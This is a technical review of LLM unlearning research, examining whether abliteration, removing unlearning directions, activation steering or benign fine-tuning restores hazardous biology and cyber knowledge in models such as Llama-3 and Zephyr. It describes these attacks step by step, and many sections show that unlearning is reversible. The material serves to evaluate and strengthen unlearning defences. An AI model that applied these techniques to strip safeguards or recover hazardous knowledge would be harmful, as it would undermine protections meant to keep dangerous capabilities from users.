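Shen and colleagues tried to break their own method, LUNAR, in four ways. In the reverse-direction test, an attacker knows which layers LUNAR changed and the exact unlearning vector for each, and subtracts the vectors while the model runs. The other tests were skipping the changed layers, storing the weights in four bits, and rephrasing the questions. The table gives ROUGE-1 on the forget set of PISTOL, the benchmark with the invented contracts. A higher score means the model gave more of the correct answer.

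| Model | After LUNAR | Vector subtracted | Layers skipped | Four-bit weights | Questions rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.117 | 0.167 | 0.019 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.150 | 0.060 | 0.036 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.012 | 0.160 | 0.115 | 0.000 | 0.025 |

Subtracting the vector restored nothing in the first two models and only a little in the third. The researchers attributed the small gains from skipping layers to stray matching words and lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers. They expected LUNAR to withstand quantization because it makes large changes to a few weights. Many other methods make tiny changes to most of the weights, which quantization can round away.

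Their explanation for the reverse-direction result is a hypothesis, and an interesting one. They suggest that many different activations lead to refusal, while recalling a fact requires an activation very close to the right one. Training never brings the loss all the way to zero, so each activation ends up slightly off target. Write that error as e(x):

a*(x) = a(x) + u + e(x)

Subtracting u leaves a(x) + e(x), which may be too far from a(x) for the model to recall the date.

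If this is right, LUNAR resists the attack because its training was imprecise. With no error, subtracting u would restore the original activation exactly and the model would recall the contract. It seems unwise to rely on this error, because nobody designed it as protection and a developer who trained the model more thoroughly could weaken the protection without noticing. It is also hard to tell from the scores what the models did after the subtraction, because a model that kept refusing and a model that produced nonsense could both score 0.000.

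Removing the general refusal direction r is different from subtracting u, and LUNAR does not test it in its robustness section. Subtracting u shifts every activation by a fixed amount and works only if the result is close to the original activation. Projecting out r deletes the activation's entire component along r, including any part of the error e(x) in that direction. The rest of u and e(x) remains, so this does not restore the original activation either. But restoring it may be unnecessary if the component along r is what causes later layers to produce a refusal.

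If the error has blurred the detail that identifies the contract, an abliterated LUNAR model would probably stop refusing and invent a date. If the detail is intact and the refusal was hiding it, the model might give the right date. Neither the reverse-direction test nor the other three tests can distinguish these cases.

### Steering RMU along the refusal direction

RMU works on activations too, but its target has no meaning. It trains the model so that the activations on forget-set text approach a fixed random vector, while those on the retain set stay close to the original. The loss on the forget set is the average of

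‖a*(x) − c·v‖²

where v is the random vector and c sets its length. The model stops giving correct answers because later layers receive something close to noise, and it often produces incoherent text as a result.

Dang and colleagues asked what would happen if the vector did mean something. They designed two variants, representational addition (RAd) and representational ablation (RAb), which change the target for forget-set text:

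- RAd: a(x) + c·w
- RAb: a(x) − c·(w·a(x))·w

Here w is a vector of length one that stands for a concept such as truthfulness, positive sentiment or refusal. RAd adds the concept to the activation, and RAb subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it. When c is 1, RAb's target is the same projection that abliteration uses. w comes from a simple classifier trained to separate two groups of prompts. For refusal, the groups were harmful and harmless instructions, so w should be close to the direction that someone abliterating the model would estimate.

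In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, RAd with the refusal vector lowered accuracy on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, from 58.7% to 31.8%, fairly close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on the general knowledge test MMLU fell only from 63.8% to 62.5%. But the model also refused 100% of a set of harmless instructions, up from 3.8%, so it would have been useless for chat even though its MMLU score showed little damage. In Zephyr-7B, refusals of harmless instructions rose much less, from 8.6% to 37.5%.

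RAd with a random vector lowered the same Llama model's WMDP accuracy to 34.0%, almost as low as with the refusal vector, and barely affected refusals. So most of the drop in accuracy doesn't require the refusal direction. The two versions should still respond very differently to abliteration, because its projection would remove nearly all of the shift made with the refusal vector but very little of the shift made with a random one.

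RAb with the refusal vector is unusual because it unlearns and uncensors at once. It cut the Llama model's refusals of harmful instructions from 98.1% to 1.9% and its WMDP accuracy to 38.4%. MMLU accuracy also fell, by 8.7 points, so some of the apparent forgetting was general damage. Still, the result shows that removing the refusal component from activations can also lower accuracy on hazardous questions. Abliterating such a model afterwards should change little, since little of the refusal component would be left to remove.

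Dang and colleagues built both variants to study side effects, and did not present them as improvements on RMU. They accept that the variants may only mask knowledge. They also mention a similar method, ReVa, which replaces RMU's random vector with a refusal vector to make the unlearned model more honest, so the idea already has a use beyond studying side effects.

### Lowering the probability of the answer

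Gradient ascent and NPO work on the model's output and do not specify a replacement. Ordinary training raises the probability of the right answer, and gradient ascent runs it backwards by minimizing the average of

log π(y|x)

on the forget set. This has no lower limit, so training can continue to push long after the answer has become unlikely, and it may ruin the model in the process.

NPO adds a brake. Its loss is

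−(2/β) log σ( −β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) )

and the strength of its push, relative to gradient ascent, depends on how far the answer has already fallen. It is 1 at the start. With β = 0.4, it drops to about 0.27 when the answer is a hundred times less likely than it was originally, and to about 0.12 when it is a thousand times less likely.

Neither method teaches the model to refuse, which explains why it invents contract dates instead of refusing. If the knowledge survives, something other than refusal is blocking it. An edit aimed at refusals could still disturb that block by accident, but there is no particular reason to expect this.

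### Do models that refuse still know?

One way to find out whether a method forgets by refusing is to use a test that doesn't let the model refuse. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, with models that process images as well as text. They fine-tuned the models on invented people, each with a photograph and a biography, then had them forget 5% of these people. Their forced-choice test offers four options and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D, so a tendency to answer "I don't know" can't lower the score.

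The researchers' steering baseline adds a direction to the model's activations while it runs. They estimated the direction from 32 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they asked for an accurate answer or for "I don't know". The model replied with exactly "I don't know" to 92.5% of 120 questions about the forgotten people and answered none correctly. When it had to choose from multiple-choice options, it was right 45.83% of the time.

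This experiment shows that a model can appear to have forgotten everything while the probabilities it assigns to the answer options still favor the right ones. It can't show that unlearning by refusal leaves knowledge behind, because no unlearning method had been applied to the model. Its weights were unchanged, so the knowledge was certainly there.

It also shows the limits of the forced-choice test. The same model scored 64.17% without steering, and guessing gives 25%, so the test recovered only about 53% of the model's advantage over guessing, although all the knowledge was still in its weights. If the test can miss almost half of the knowledge a model still has, a score close to 25% is weaker evidence of forgetting than it looks. With 120 questions, chance alone could also move the score by about nine points in either direction.

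A version of the researchers' own method with the forgetting part switched off is a better guide to trained refusal, because the researchers changed this model's weights to train it to acknowledge that it lacked the information. In open conversation, it averaged 4.10 out of 5 for appropriate refusals, but it still chose the right answer 50.00% of the time in the forced-choice test. So in this case, at least, refusal training left much of the knowledge accessible.

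### Separating forgetting from refusing

The full method, forget-aware self-distillation (FASD), trains forgetting and refusing separately. Chen and colleagues combine three signals, which they call channels:

1. The knowledge channel lowers the probability of the answer itself with a loss like NPO's. It applies only to the words that carry the fact, such as the name in "The person's name is Jasper Norwood". Training feeds in the correct answer for this purpose, so the push continues even when the model's own replies are all refusals.
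2. The behavior channel teaches the model to admit ignorance. A frozen copy of the original model, prompted to act as if it has no information about the person, scores each word of the replies that the training model generates. The training model learns to match those scores.
3. The retain channel does much the same for people the model should remember, with a frozen copy that has been given the correct answer.

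In the behavior channel, if a reply already contains "Jasper", the frozen copy tends to continue with "Norwood" despite its instructions. The training model would then learn the name again, so the researchers remove the target words from the copy's predictions before training on them.

After FASD, forced-choice accuracy was 15.83%, which is below chance. That could be a problem in itself. A model trained hard against the right answer might always rank it last, and anyone who noticed could recover the fact by choosing the least likely option. The rank test checks for this by recording where the right answer falls among the four options:

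| Position of the right answer | Before unlearning | After FASD |
|---|---|---|
| First | 77 | 19 |
| Second | 31 | 36 |
| Third | 11 | 36 |
| Last | 1 | 29 |

The average position moved from 1.47 to 2.63, compared with 2.5 for random ordering. Always choosing the last option would be right 24.17% of the time, no better than guessing. The best rule of this kind, chosen after seeing the results, reached 30.0%, which the researchers found was well within what chance would produce. When they moved the options so that each appeared once in every position, accuracy was 27.71%.

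These results are better evidence of forgetting than a low score alone, but two other results make them less convincing. The first is that with the behavior channel removed, forced-choice accuracy was 58.33%, close to the 64.17% before unlearning. The knowledge channel on its own had therefore barely reduced the model's preference for the right answers. Only the two channels together did, and it isn't clear why. It would be too simple to say that the knowledge channel erases the fact and the behavior channel shapes how the model responds.

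The second concerns a separate test set, with rephrased questions and altered photographs of the same forgotten people. The model that had scored 5.00% on ordinary multiple-choice questions scored 40.00% on this set, compared with 60.83% before unlearning. The altered photographs are the more likely cause, because rephrasing alone had not raised its score. The model had apparently kept some of the knowledge, and the unlearning had failed to cover these other ways of eliciting it. A smaller model from the same family scored only 7.50% on this set, so the weakness may not be general.

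Chen and colleagues also tried prompts that told the model to ignore its refusals, and prompts that began its answer for it. Neither kind brought the facts back. But none of these tests changed the model's weights, so they don't show what would happen if someone abliterated a FASD model.

### Predicted exposure

The table groups the methods by what probably blocks the answer. The last column gives predictions, not measurements, of how exposed each method is to abliteration, based on the method's objective and how closely its effect should align with the general refusal direction. The predictions do not cover uncensoring fine-tunes, which can disturb blocks unrelated to refusal.

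| Method | What probably blocks the answer | Predicted exposure to abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| RAd with a refusal vector | A shift along the refusal direction | High |
| LUNAR with harmful reference prompts | A shift towards activations on harmful requests | High, if the forget set looks harmless to the model |
| RULE | A learned habit of refusing the subject | Moderate to high |
| "I don't know" fine-tuning | A learned claim of ignorance | Moderate |
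| IDK-AP | The same claim, kept away from retained subjects | Moderate |
| LUNAR with unverifiable reference prompts | A shift towards activations on unanswerable questions | Moderate |
| DPO with refusals preferred | A refusal, a less likely answer, or both | Low to moderate, depending on the mixture |
| FASD | A less likely answer, with a refusal on top | Low; the model may start guessing |
| Substitute answers (Harry Potter) | A generic answer in place of the real one | Low |
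| NPO and gradient ascent | A less likely answer | Low |
| RMU | Activations close to a random vector | Low |
| RAb with a refusal vector | Activations with the refusal component already removed | Low |

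## Does removing the refusal direction bring unlearned knowledge back?

Several researchers have tested unlearned models by deleting a direction from their activations. Some delete the refusal direction, as in abliteration. Others delete the unlearning direction, which they find by comparing the original and unlearned models on forget-set prompts.

Removing the refusal direction and removing the unlearning direction use the same projection formula, so the two experiments are easy to confuse. Only an answer restored by removing the refusal direction counts as collateral reversal. If removing the unlearning direction restores an answer, the knowledge was still in the weights, but an ordinary uncensoring edit might not recover it. Someone who only wants a model that refuses less has no reason to look for the unlearning direction, and may not know that the model has a forget set.

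### The one valid test of the refusal direction

The most direct test is the LessWrong study of unlearned Llama models, which its author carried out in a project sprint run by BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety courses. The author took six public copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to unlearn WMDP's biology material, each with a different method. The methods included RMU, NPO and IDK-AP, as well as GradDiff, which runs gradient ascent on the forget set while training normally on the retain set. The other two, ILU-RMU and NPO-ILU, add a component intended to make the unlearning survive later fine-tuning.

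For each copy, the author looked for a refusal direction, removed it, and counted refusals on harmful requests that weren't used to estimate it. This check came before the knowledge test because, if a copy still refused, its score couldn't show whether refusal had been hiding knowledge. The author also removed several control directions, one built by the same procedure and the rest random, to see whether removing other directions would raise the score.

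Only ILU-RMU passed the check. Removing the refusal direction cut its refusals from 98% to 0%, but its WMDP accuracy did not recover. The 95% confidence interval excluded gains of more than 1.4 percentage points. Unlearning had lowered accuracy by about 39 points, from 73.2% to 34.3%, so removing the direction restored at most about 4% of the loss. Removing the control directions made no difference either.

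This is a fairly strong negative result for one model, but it is also expected, because a push towards a random vector should be nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction. The experiment supports the prediction that RMU-like methods are not very vulnerable to abliteration. It does not show what happens to a model that forgot by learning to refuse.

### Why the other five copies gave no answer

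The copies failed the check for different reasons. Their MMLU scores before any direction was removed show how much general ability each had kept. Guessing on MMLU gives a score of 25%.

| Copy | MMLU accuracy | Result of the refusal check |
|---|---|---|
| ILU-RMU | 65.3% | Valid: refusals fell from 98% to 0% |
| RMU | 62.5% | Removing the direction only partly reduced refusals |
| NPO-ILU | 54.7% | Text too incoherent to count refusals |
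| NPO | 54.6% | Text too incoherent to count refusals |
| IDK-AP | 47.3% | No refusals to remove |
| GradDiff | 24.9% | Refusals fell, but the text was too broken to interpret |

GradDiff had lost nearly everything, which is clear from its MMLU score. The two NPO copies scored about 55% on MMLU but produced incoherent text, so anyone who looked only at benchmark scores would have thought they were usable.

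IDK-AP is the most disappointing gap because it was the only one of the six methods that taught the model to reply "I don't know", so removing the refusal direction seemed most likely to reverse its unlearning. The original Llama model refused 98% of the harmful requests, while the IDK-AP copy refused 0%. The study doesn't explain why, but the method's answer-preservation term may have made the model less likely to decline any request.

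The IDK-AP copy had already lost its general refusals, yet its WMDP accuracy was only about 35%, so the mechanism that makes Llama refuse harmful requests was probably not what kept the score down. This is weaker evidence than removing the refusal direction would give, because the unlearning may have overridden the refusal mechanism instead of deleting it, and the model may decline biology questions through a separate mechanism.

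A better test would be to estimate a direction from biology questions that this copy declines and other questions that it answers, then remove that direction. Another would be to remove the original Llama model's refusal direction from the IDK-AP copy. The study reports neither test, so it leaves untested the central prediction that abliteration can restore knowledge hidden by refusal-based unlearning.

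### Removing the unlearning direction

The same LessWrong study then removed the unlearning direction, an idea from Arditi and Chughtai (2024), who had used it to recover knowledge from Zephyr-7B, another small open-weight model, after RMU unlearning. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to other unlearning methods on Zephyr. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions in both studies.

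| Model and method | Original | Unlearned | Direction removed | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 73.2% | 28.0% | 53.9% | 57% |
| Llama-3-8B, ILU-RMU | 73.2% | 34.3% | 57.9% | 61% |
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | 73.2% | 26.6% | 56.4% | 64% |
| Llama-3-8B, IDK-AP | 73.2% | 34.9% | 42.1% | 19% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 64.4% | 29.9% | 64.7% | 101% |
| Zephyr-7B, NPO | 64.4% | 29.5% | 45.1% | 45% |
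| Zephyr-7B, DPO | 64.4% | 27.9% | 50.7% | 62% |

ILU-RMU gives the clearest comparison, because both experiments used the same copy of the model. Removing its unlearning direction restored 61% of the lost accuracy, while removing its refusal direction restored essentially none. This means much of the knowledge was still in the model after unlearning, and refusal wasn't what blocked it.

Some of the Llama figures are probably a little high. They are the best results the author obtained, and for the four methods other than RMU and ILU-RMU, the author tried 16 combinations of layer and averaging method on each copy. Choosing the highest of 16 scores favors scores raised by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the larger gains, though, since removing control directions produced no significant recovery and MMLU accuracy stayed flat. GradDiff and NPO-ILU showed no confirmed recovery.

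The 64% for NPO is the most doubtful result. That copy wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt, so its better accuracy on four-option multiple-choice questions may not mean that it could use the knowledge.

### How Łucki and colleagues ran their test

Łucki and colleagues tested whether unlearning protects a model better than ordinary safety training. They used a public copy of Zephyr that had been unlearned with RMU and trained four more copies themselves, one for each combination of method (NPO or DPO) and subject (biology or cyber security). The table above uses the biology copies. They had a GPT-4 model write about 10,000 multiple-choice training questions from each of WMDP's document collections.

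In the DPO training, the preferred reply to a hazardous question was one of 80 refusals, and the rejected reply was the correct option. For harmless questions, the correct option was preferred and a refusal was rejected. The researchers present the DPO copies as examples of safety training, but the copies also fit the definition of refusal-based unlearning, because the refusals covered the forget set rather than harmful requests in general. Many of the 80 refusals cited ethics, law or guidelines, so they resembled policy refusals more than "I don't know".

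They then computed a separate direction for every layer by comparing the original and unlearned models on forget-set questions, and removed each one while the model ran. Because the directions come from that comparison, they are unlearning directions. The paper calls them "refusal directions", which makes it easy to confuse the two experiments.

The RMU model's score recovered completely, to slightly above the original. Arditi and Chughtai had removed one direction from all layers and reached a score of 54.2%, which closed 70% of the gap, so using a different direction for each layer improved recovery noticeably. For RMU, removing the directions at layers 5, 6 and 7, the layers that the unlearning had changed, was enough. Removing only the layer 7 direction gave 56.7%.

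This pattern suggests that RMU adds something like noise at one point in the model, and that the later layers can still use the original information once the noise is gone. The activations for different questions evidently stayed distinct enough to allow a full recovery.

By contrast, removing a direction at a single layer never brought NPO or DPO above about 38%. The larger gains required changes at every layer, which also lowered MMLU accuracy from 52.1% to 45.6% for NPO and from 49.7% to 46.7% for DPO. For RMU, MMLU accuracy hardly changed.

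Removing the directions from the NPO copy that had unlearned cyber security broke the model. Its MMLU accuracy fell to 25.6%, so the drop in its accuracy on WMDP's cyber security questions, from 32.7% to 23.4%, is not evidence that the knowledge was gone. A gentler edit at one layer kept MMLU at 55.4% and gave 35.0% on the cyber questions.

### A direction found without the original model

In a test that falls between the two experiments, Łucki and colleagues looked for directions using only the unlearned model. They subtracted its average activation on harmless text (either Wikipedia articles or MMLU questions) from its average activation on forget-set questions.

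| Method | Wikipedia comparison | MMLU comparison | Comparison with original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 52.5% | 54.6% | 64.9% |
| NPO | 49.4% | 42.2% | 45.7% |
| DPO | 47.8% | 56.1% | 56.1% |

The last column repeats the main experiment with slightly different results. DPO differs most, at 56.1% here and 50.7% in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the gap.

Removing the direction found with the MMLU comparison raised the DPO copy's accuracy to 56.1%, recovering about 77% of what it had lost. This copy had learned to refuse forget-set questions and answer ordinary ones, so a direction that separates the two is, for this model, a kind of refusal direction. This result comes closest in either study to demonstrating that removing refusals can undo refusal-based unlearning.

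This doesn't quite show that removing the refusal direction brings unlearned knowledge back, for two reasons. Besides refusal, the direction contains whatever else distinguishes dangerous biology from general knowledge. The researchers also estimated it from forget-set questions, which someone abliterating a model for other purposes would not normally have. A direction estimated from general harmful requests might overlap with it a lot or hardly at all, and nobody seems to have measured the overlap for the DPO copy.

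The two kinds of prompt can mix, however. A broad collection of harmful requests may well include some about dangerous biology. Suppose that a tenth of the requests fall within the forget set. Let the ordinary difference between harmful and harmless prompts have length R, and suppose that unlearning shifts forget-set activations by a vector of length L perpendicular to it. The shift adds 0.1L to the harmful average, so the cosine between the estimated refusal direction and the shift is

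0.1L / √(R² + (0.1L)²)

If L equals R, the cosine is about 0.10, and the projection leaves more than 99% of the shift's length. If L is ten times R, the cosine is about 0.71, and the projection leaves about 71%. An unlearning method that moves activations very far could therefore distort the refusal direction that a later user estimates, which would make the unlearning partly vulnerable to abliteration. RMU might be such a method, since Dang and colleagues cite a claim that it works mainly by lengthening the activations on forget-set text. But this is only a calculation, and the null result for ILU-RMU shows no sign of the effect.

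### When unlearning follows a refusal vector

RAd allows a comparison between a model that unlearned along a refusal vector and one that unlearned along a random vector, since the two differ mainly in the vector's direction. Dang and colleagues unlearned copies of Zephyr with both RAd and RAb, then removed the unlearning direction with the procedure from the earlier Zephyr study. Before unlearning, Zephyr scored 63.9% on the biology questions.

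| Method and vector | After unlearning | Unlearning direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| RAd, random | 26.8% | 62.8% |
| RAd, refusal | 26.2% | 62.5% |
| RAb, random | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| RAb, refusal | 48.3% | 60.6% |

For RAd, the kind of vector made almost no difference to deliberate recovery. In both versions, removing the direction restored about 96% or 97% of the lost accuracy. Vectors for truthfulness and positive sentiment gave similar results.

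Unlearning with the refusal vector is probably much easier to undo by accident than unlearning with a random vector. With a random vector, someone would have to look for the unlearning direction. With the refusal vector, that direction should lie close to the refusal direction, so ordinary abliteration might remove much of it. The 62.5% is the best available estimate of what abliteration could restore in the worst case, where the unlearning and refusal directions coincide. It is still an estimate because the researchers removed the measured difference between the models at each layer, rather than a refusal direction estimated from harmful requests.

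Removing the refusal direction also repaired broader damage that unlearning had done to the model, which may explain part of the gain. In the refusal version, the edit raised MMLU accuracy from 51.7% to 58.1%, almost the original model's score.

Dang and colleagues also found that a direction estimated from text on one subject could restore knowledge of another. In the refusal version of RAd, the biology direction raised accuracy on the cyber security questions from 27.2% to 42.3%, compared with 43.3% in the original model. The training had pushed both subjects along the same vector, which would explain the result. A developer who uses one vector for several forbidden subjects risks letting a single direction restore knowledge of all of them.

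RAd seems to work only with a fixed vector. Training with one lowered combined accuracy on WMDP's biology and cyber questions from 54.4% to 26.5%, but drawing a new random vector at each training step lowered it only to 53.1%. The changing targets apparently pulled the activations in conflicting directions that canceled out. The consistent shift that makes RAd effective therefore also gives an attacker a single direction to remove.

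### RAb is more exposed than its formula suggests

RAb with a random vector barely unlearned anything, so there was little knowledge to recover. With the refusal version, removing the unlearning direction restored most of the lost knowledge. This may seem odd if RAb has already deleted the refusal component, since a second deletion would have nothing to remove.

The explanation is probably the size of the change. RAb's training target leaves a component along the refusal vector w equal to

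(1 − c)(w·a(x))

When the scaling factor c is 1, the target component is zero, and later abliteration should have little effect. But Dang and colleagues used c = 40 for this copy of Zephyr, which makes the target component −39 times the original, so the training reverses the component and greatly enlarges it.

Projecting out w would remove this large reversed component and leave roughly the activation of an abliterated copy of the original model. The prediction that abliteration would barely affect RAb holds only when c is close to 1. With the researchers' setting, the RAb copy could be highly exposed, even though unlearning had already cut its refusals of harmful instructions from 90.3% to 49.0%.

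### Adding a direction instead of removing one

Someone can also try to reawaken knowledge by adding a direction that points towards it. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, tested this on three chat models after five kinds of unlearning, with Harry Potter, Star Wars and William Shakespeare as the subjects to forget. For each question, an attacker computes

Δ = (activation on the question) − (activation on the same question without the name)

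For Ilse Varnholt, the attacker would compare the model's activations on "Where was Ilse Varnholt born?" with its activations on a version that names nobody in particular. Subtracting the second from the first removes much of the effect of the wording and leaves what the model associates with her. The attacker then adds such differences to the unlearned model's activations.

Gradient ascent was the only method that consistently kept the attack's results close to chance in all three models, but it may not have erased the knowledge. In one Llama model, it reduced the overlap between the model's replies and the correct answers to zero but left some of the internal patterns that the researchers associate with knowledge almost unchanged.

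To measure these patterns, Peleg and colleagues collect the differences Δ from many questions about a subject and ask how widely they scatter. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of their total size along independent directions, the entropy is

S₂ = −log₂(p₁² + p₂² + ...)

The measure is 0 when all the differences lie along one line and 3 when they spread evenly over eight directions. The hypothesis is that questions about a familiar subject shift the activations in similar ways, while questions about an unknown subject shift them in many unrelated ways. In ten models, this measure and eight others separated questions about Harry Potter from questions about the invented authors in TOFU. However, the Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, while TOFU's concern different people, so some of the spread may come from the variety of subjects rather than the model's ignorance of them.

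Steering tended to work better on models with higher entropy after unlearning, with a correlation of 0.48 across about 45 models. The researchers suggest that scattered activations may give an attacker more directions to exploit. But for a different attack, which puts examples in the prompt, a related measure of scatter showed the opposite relationship. When the researchers kept only the 26 or 27 models that had forgotten the subject and retained enough other knowledge, the relationship between entropy and steering success was no longer statistically significant. So entropy isn't yet a reliable way to tell which unlearned models are safe from steering.

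None of this bears directly on refusal-based unlearning. Peleg and colleagues included a version of DPO, but it used replies from the retain set, rather than refusals, as the preferred replies. The attack also requires someone to choose the forgotten subject and build directions for it, so a successful attack would show that the knowledge survived but not that an uncensoring edit would bring it back.

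### Why refusal-trained models were not the easiest to reverse

The models trained to refuse were not the easiest to restore, though we might expect them to be if refusal-based unlearning merely hides knowledge. In Zephyr, the DPO copy recovered less than the RMU copy but more than the NPO copy. In Llama, IDK-AP recovered the least of the four methods that showed any gain.

This is partly because these tests removed the unlearning direction, so they measured how much of a method's effect lies along one direction at each layer, whether or not that effect is related to refusal. RMU trains activations towards a single vector, so a single projection can undo much of its effect. DPO trains on replies and doesn't specify how the activations should change. In Zephyr, DPO spread its changes over many layers, which makes them harder to remove with a few projections even if the knowledge is intact.

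The scoring also favors this result, because WMDP ignores refusals. If DPO had only taught Zephyr to prefer a refusal to all four answer letters, without changing how it ranked them, its score would have stayed near 64%, leaving nothing to recover. The score fell to 27.9%, so the training must also have changed the ranking. A likely reason is that the rejected reply for every hazardous training question contained the letter of the correct option.

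The DPO copy had therefore done more than learn to refuse, and the IDK-AP copy's low score suggests the same of that copy. If training disturbed how a model ranks the answers, removing the refusal would not necessarily repair the ranking. So WMDP is a poor test of the purest form of refusal-based unlearning, in which the model still ranks the right answer first but declines to give it. A better test for such a model is to compare its ordinary replies before and after removing the refusal direction.

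General damage to the model probably also limited IDK-AP's recovery. Its MMLU accuracy was 47.3%, compared with the 63.8% that Dang and colleagues measured for the original Llama model. Some of its drop in WMDP accuracy may have come from a weaker ability to answer difficult questions of any kind, which deleting one direction would not restore.

Łucki and colleagues got a different ranking with the logit lens, a technique that reads off the answer a model favors at each intermediate layer. At the best layer, they recovered 48.2% accuracy from the DPO copy, 38.6% from NPO and 31.8% from RMU. By this measure the DPO copy, which was trained to refuse, hid its knowledge least well, even though RMU was the easiest to restore by removing directions. How reversible a method appears depends partly on the tool used to test it, so the direction results don't show that refusal training hides knowledge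 more securely.

### No documented public case

No one appears to have published an evaluation of a released abliterated or uncensored copy of an unlearned model on the material it was supposed to forget. The LessWrong study comes closest, but it used a model whose refusal direction was removed for the experiment.

This absence is weak evidence that collateral reversal doesn't happen. The available surveys of uncensored models counted repositories or measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. The comparison of 23 modified Gemma copies measured general ability and changes in the weights. None of these studies tested models on a forget set, so they could not have detected whether unlearned knowledge had returned.

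There may also be few cases of people uncensoring an unlearned model. The unlearned copies of Llama and Zephyr are research models, and people who want an uncensored assistant will probably start from a popular chat model. They would also have little reason to uncensor some of the unlearned models, because the IDK-AP copy already doesn't refuse any harmful requests and the NPO copies can't hold a conversation.

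Removing a popular model's refusals could still reverse its unlearning without anyone noticing. If the developer never announced that it had unlearned a subject, the people who later removed the refusals wouldn't know to test the model on it. They might see the model answer a biology question and assume it always could.

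## Can fine-tuning undo unlearning that abliteration leaves in place?

Removing the refusal direction from the ILU-RMU copy of Llama restored at most about 4% of the accuracy it had lost, while training the same copy on school mathematics restored 61%. Fine-tuning can therefore recover much of the knowledge that an unlearned model still lacks after abliteration, even when the training data is unrelated to refusals or the forgotten subject.

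### Training on school mathematics

The LessWrong study fine-tuned all six unlearned Llama copies on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. GSM8K is further from biology than the Wikipedia text or WMDP retain set used in earlier experiments of this kind. The original Llama scored 73.2% on WMDP's biology questions.

| Copy | WMDP before | WMDP after | Gap recovered | MMLU before | MMLU after |
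|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 92% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0% | 57.8% | 61% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| GradDiff | 26.4% | 54.1% | 59% | 24.9% | 54.7% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 48% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2% | 44.3% | 37% | 54.7% | 57.1% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% | 40.4% | 14% | 47.3% | 41.1% |

Fine-tuning restored almost all the knowledge that RMU was meant to remove, while the model's general ability fell slightly. The word problems used for fine-tuning contain no virology, so the knowledge must already have been in the weights.

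A loss of refusals can't explain the ILU-RMU result, because removing this copy's refusals barely raised its accuracy, while fine-tuning it on mathematics raised accuracy by 23.8 points. Qi and colleagues, in work that Łucki and colleagues cite, found that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, which could make a model more willing to answer. But here, a general drift in the weights seems to have disturbed whatever was blocking the knowledge.

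The ILU component, which is meant to make unlearning survive later training, seems to have helped a little. Copies with ILU recovered less than those without it, though ILU-RMU still lost most of its protection.

Some of the other gains are doubtful. GradDiff's general ability recovered along with its biology score, and both NPO copies write incoherent text. The author also read a small sample of the fine-tuned models' replies, without blinding, and found that many of the newly correct answers came with reasoning that didn't support them.

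### Why the refusal-based copy moved least

IDK-AP, the "I don't know" method, recovered the least. If refusal-based unlearning were easy to reverse, one would expect IDK-AP to recover the most. The 5.2-point rise is small but probably real, since chance alone would rarely produce it on 1,273 questions.

Damage to the copy's general ability is one likely reason. The original Llama scores about 39 points above guessing on MMLU, while the fine-tuned IDK-AP copy scores about 16 points above, or roughly 41% as much. If the damage affected biology in the same proportion, a copy with all its biology knowledge intact would keep about 41% of the original's 48-point lead over guessing on WMDP and score about 45%. The IDK-AP copy scored 40.4%, not far below that.

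The same calculation gives a ceiling of about 68% for both RMU, which scored 69.5%, and ILU-RMU, which scored 57.8%. IDK-AP and ILU-RMU both got about 77% of the way from guessing to their ceilings. The calculation is rough, because unlearning may have damaged biology more or less than other subjects. But it shows how a badly damaged model can seem resistant to recovery when it just has little room to improve.

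WMDP scores also don't reflect refusals, so they would not show whether the copy had learned from fine-tuning on mathematics to attempt an answer instead of saying "I don't know".

### Ten examples from the retain set

An older result for refusal-based unlearning on Zephyr was very different. Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned their unlearned copies on ten examples from the biology retain set, and separately on five from the forget set. The original model scored 64.4%.

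| Method | Unlearned | Ten retain-set examples | Gap recovered | Five forget-set examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% | 62.4% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% | 57.3% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% | 47.4% |

Fine-tuning on the ten examples lowered MMLU scores by less than 2 points, and fine-tuning on 1,000 examples fully restored the knowledge in all three copies. With ten examples, the DPO copy, which had learned to refuse, recovered more than the NPO copy. It also recovered more than it had when the researchers removed its unlearning direction at every layer, a change that closed 62% of the gap.

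These examples are more closely related to the forgotten knowledge than the paper's term "unrelated" suggests. The retain set comes from general biology papers, with the forget-set papers and closely related topics filtered out. A paper on ordinary cell biology shares vocabulary and background with a paper on dangerous pathogens, so training on it could help a model answer some WMDP questions.

Even so, most of the knowledge must have survived the unlearning, because ten examples can't have taught the models very much. The RMU model answered about 400 more questions correctly, a rise of 31.7 points, and ten documents from outside the forget set could hardly contain that many answers. Examples from the forget set also did little better, or in NPO's case worse, although there were only half as many.

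### Fine-tunes that restored less

Dang and colleagues ran similar tests on their RAd and RAb copies of Zephyr. They trained the copies on 5 to 1,000 samples from the forget set, closely related material or Wikipedia articles. They describe full recovery after training on small numbers of forget-set or related samples, so the subject of the text seems to matter.

With only five forget-set samples, the choice of vector mattered too. The table shows biology accuracy, for which the original model's score was 63.9%.

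| Method and vector | Unlearned | Five biology samples | Five cyber security samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAd, random | 26.8% | 59.0% | 58.1% |
| RAd, refusal | 26.2% | 44.8% | 28.1% |
| RAd, truthfulness | 29.7% | 25.3% | 34.3% |
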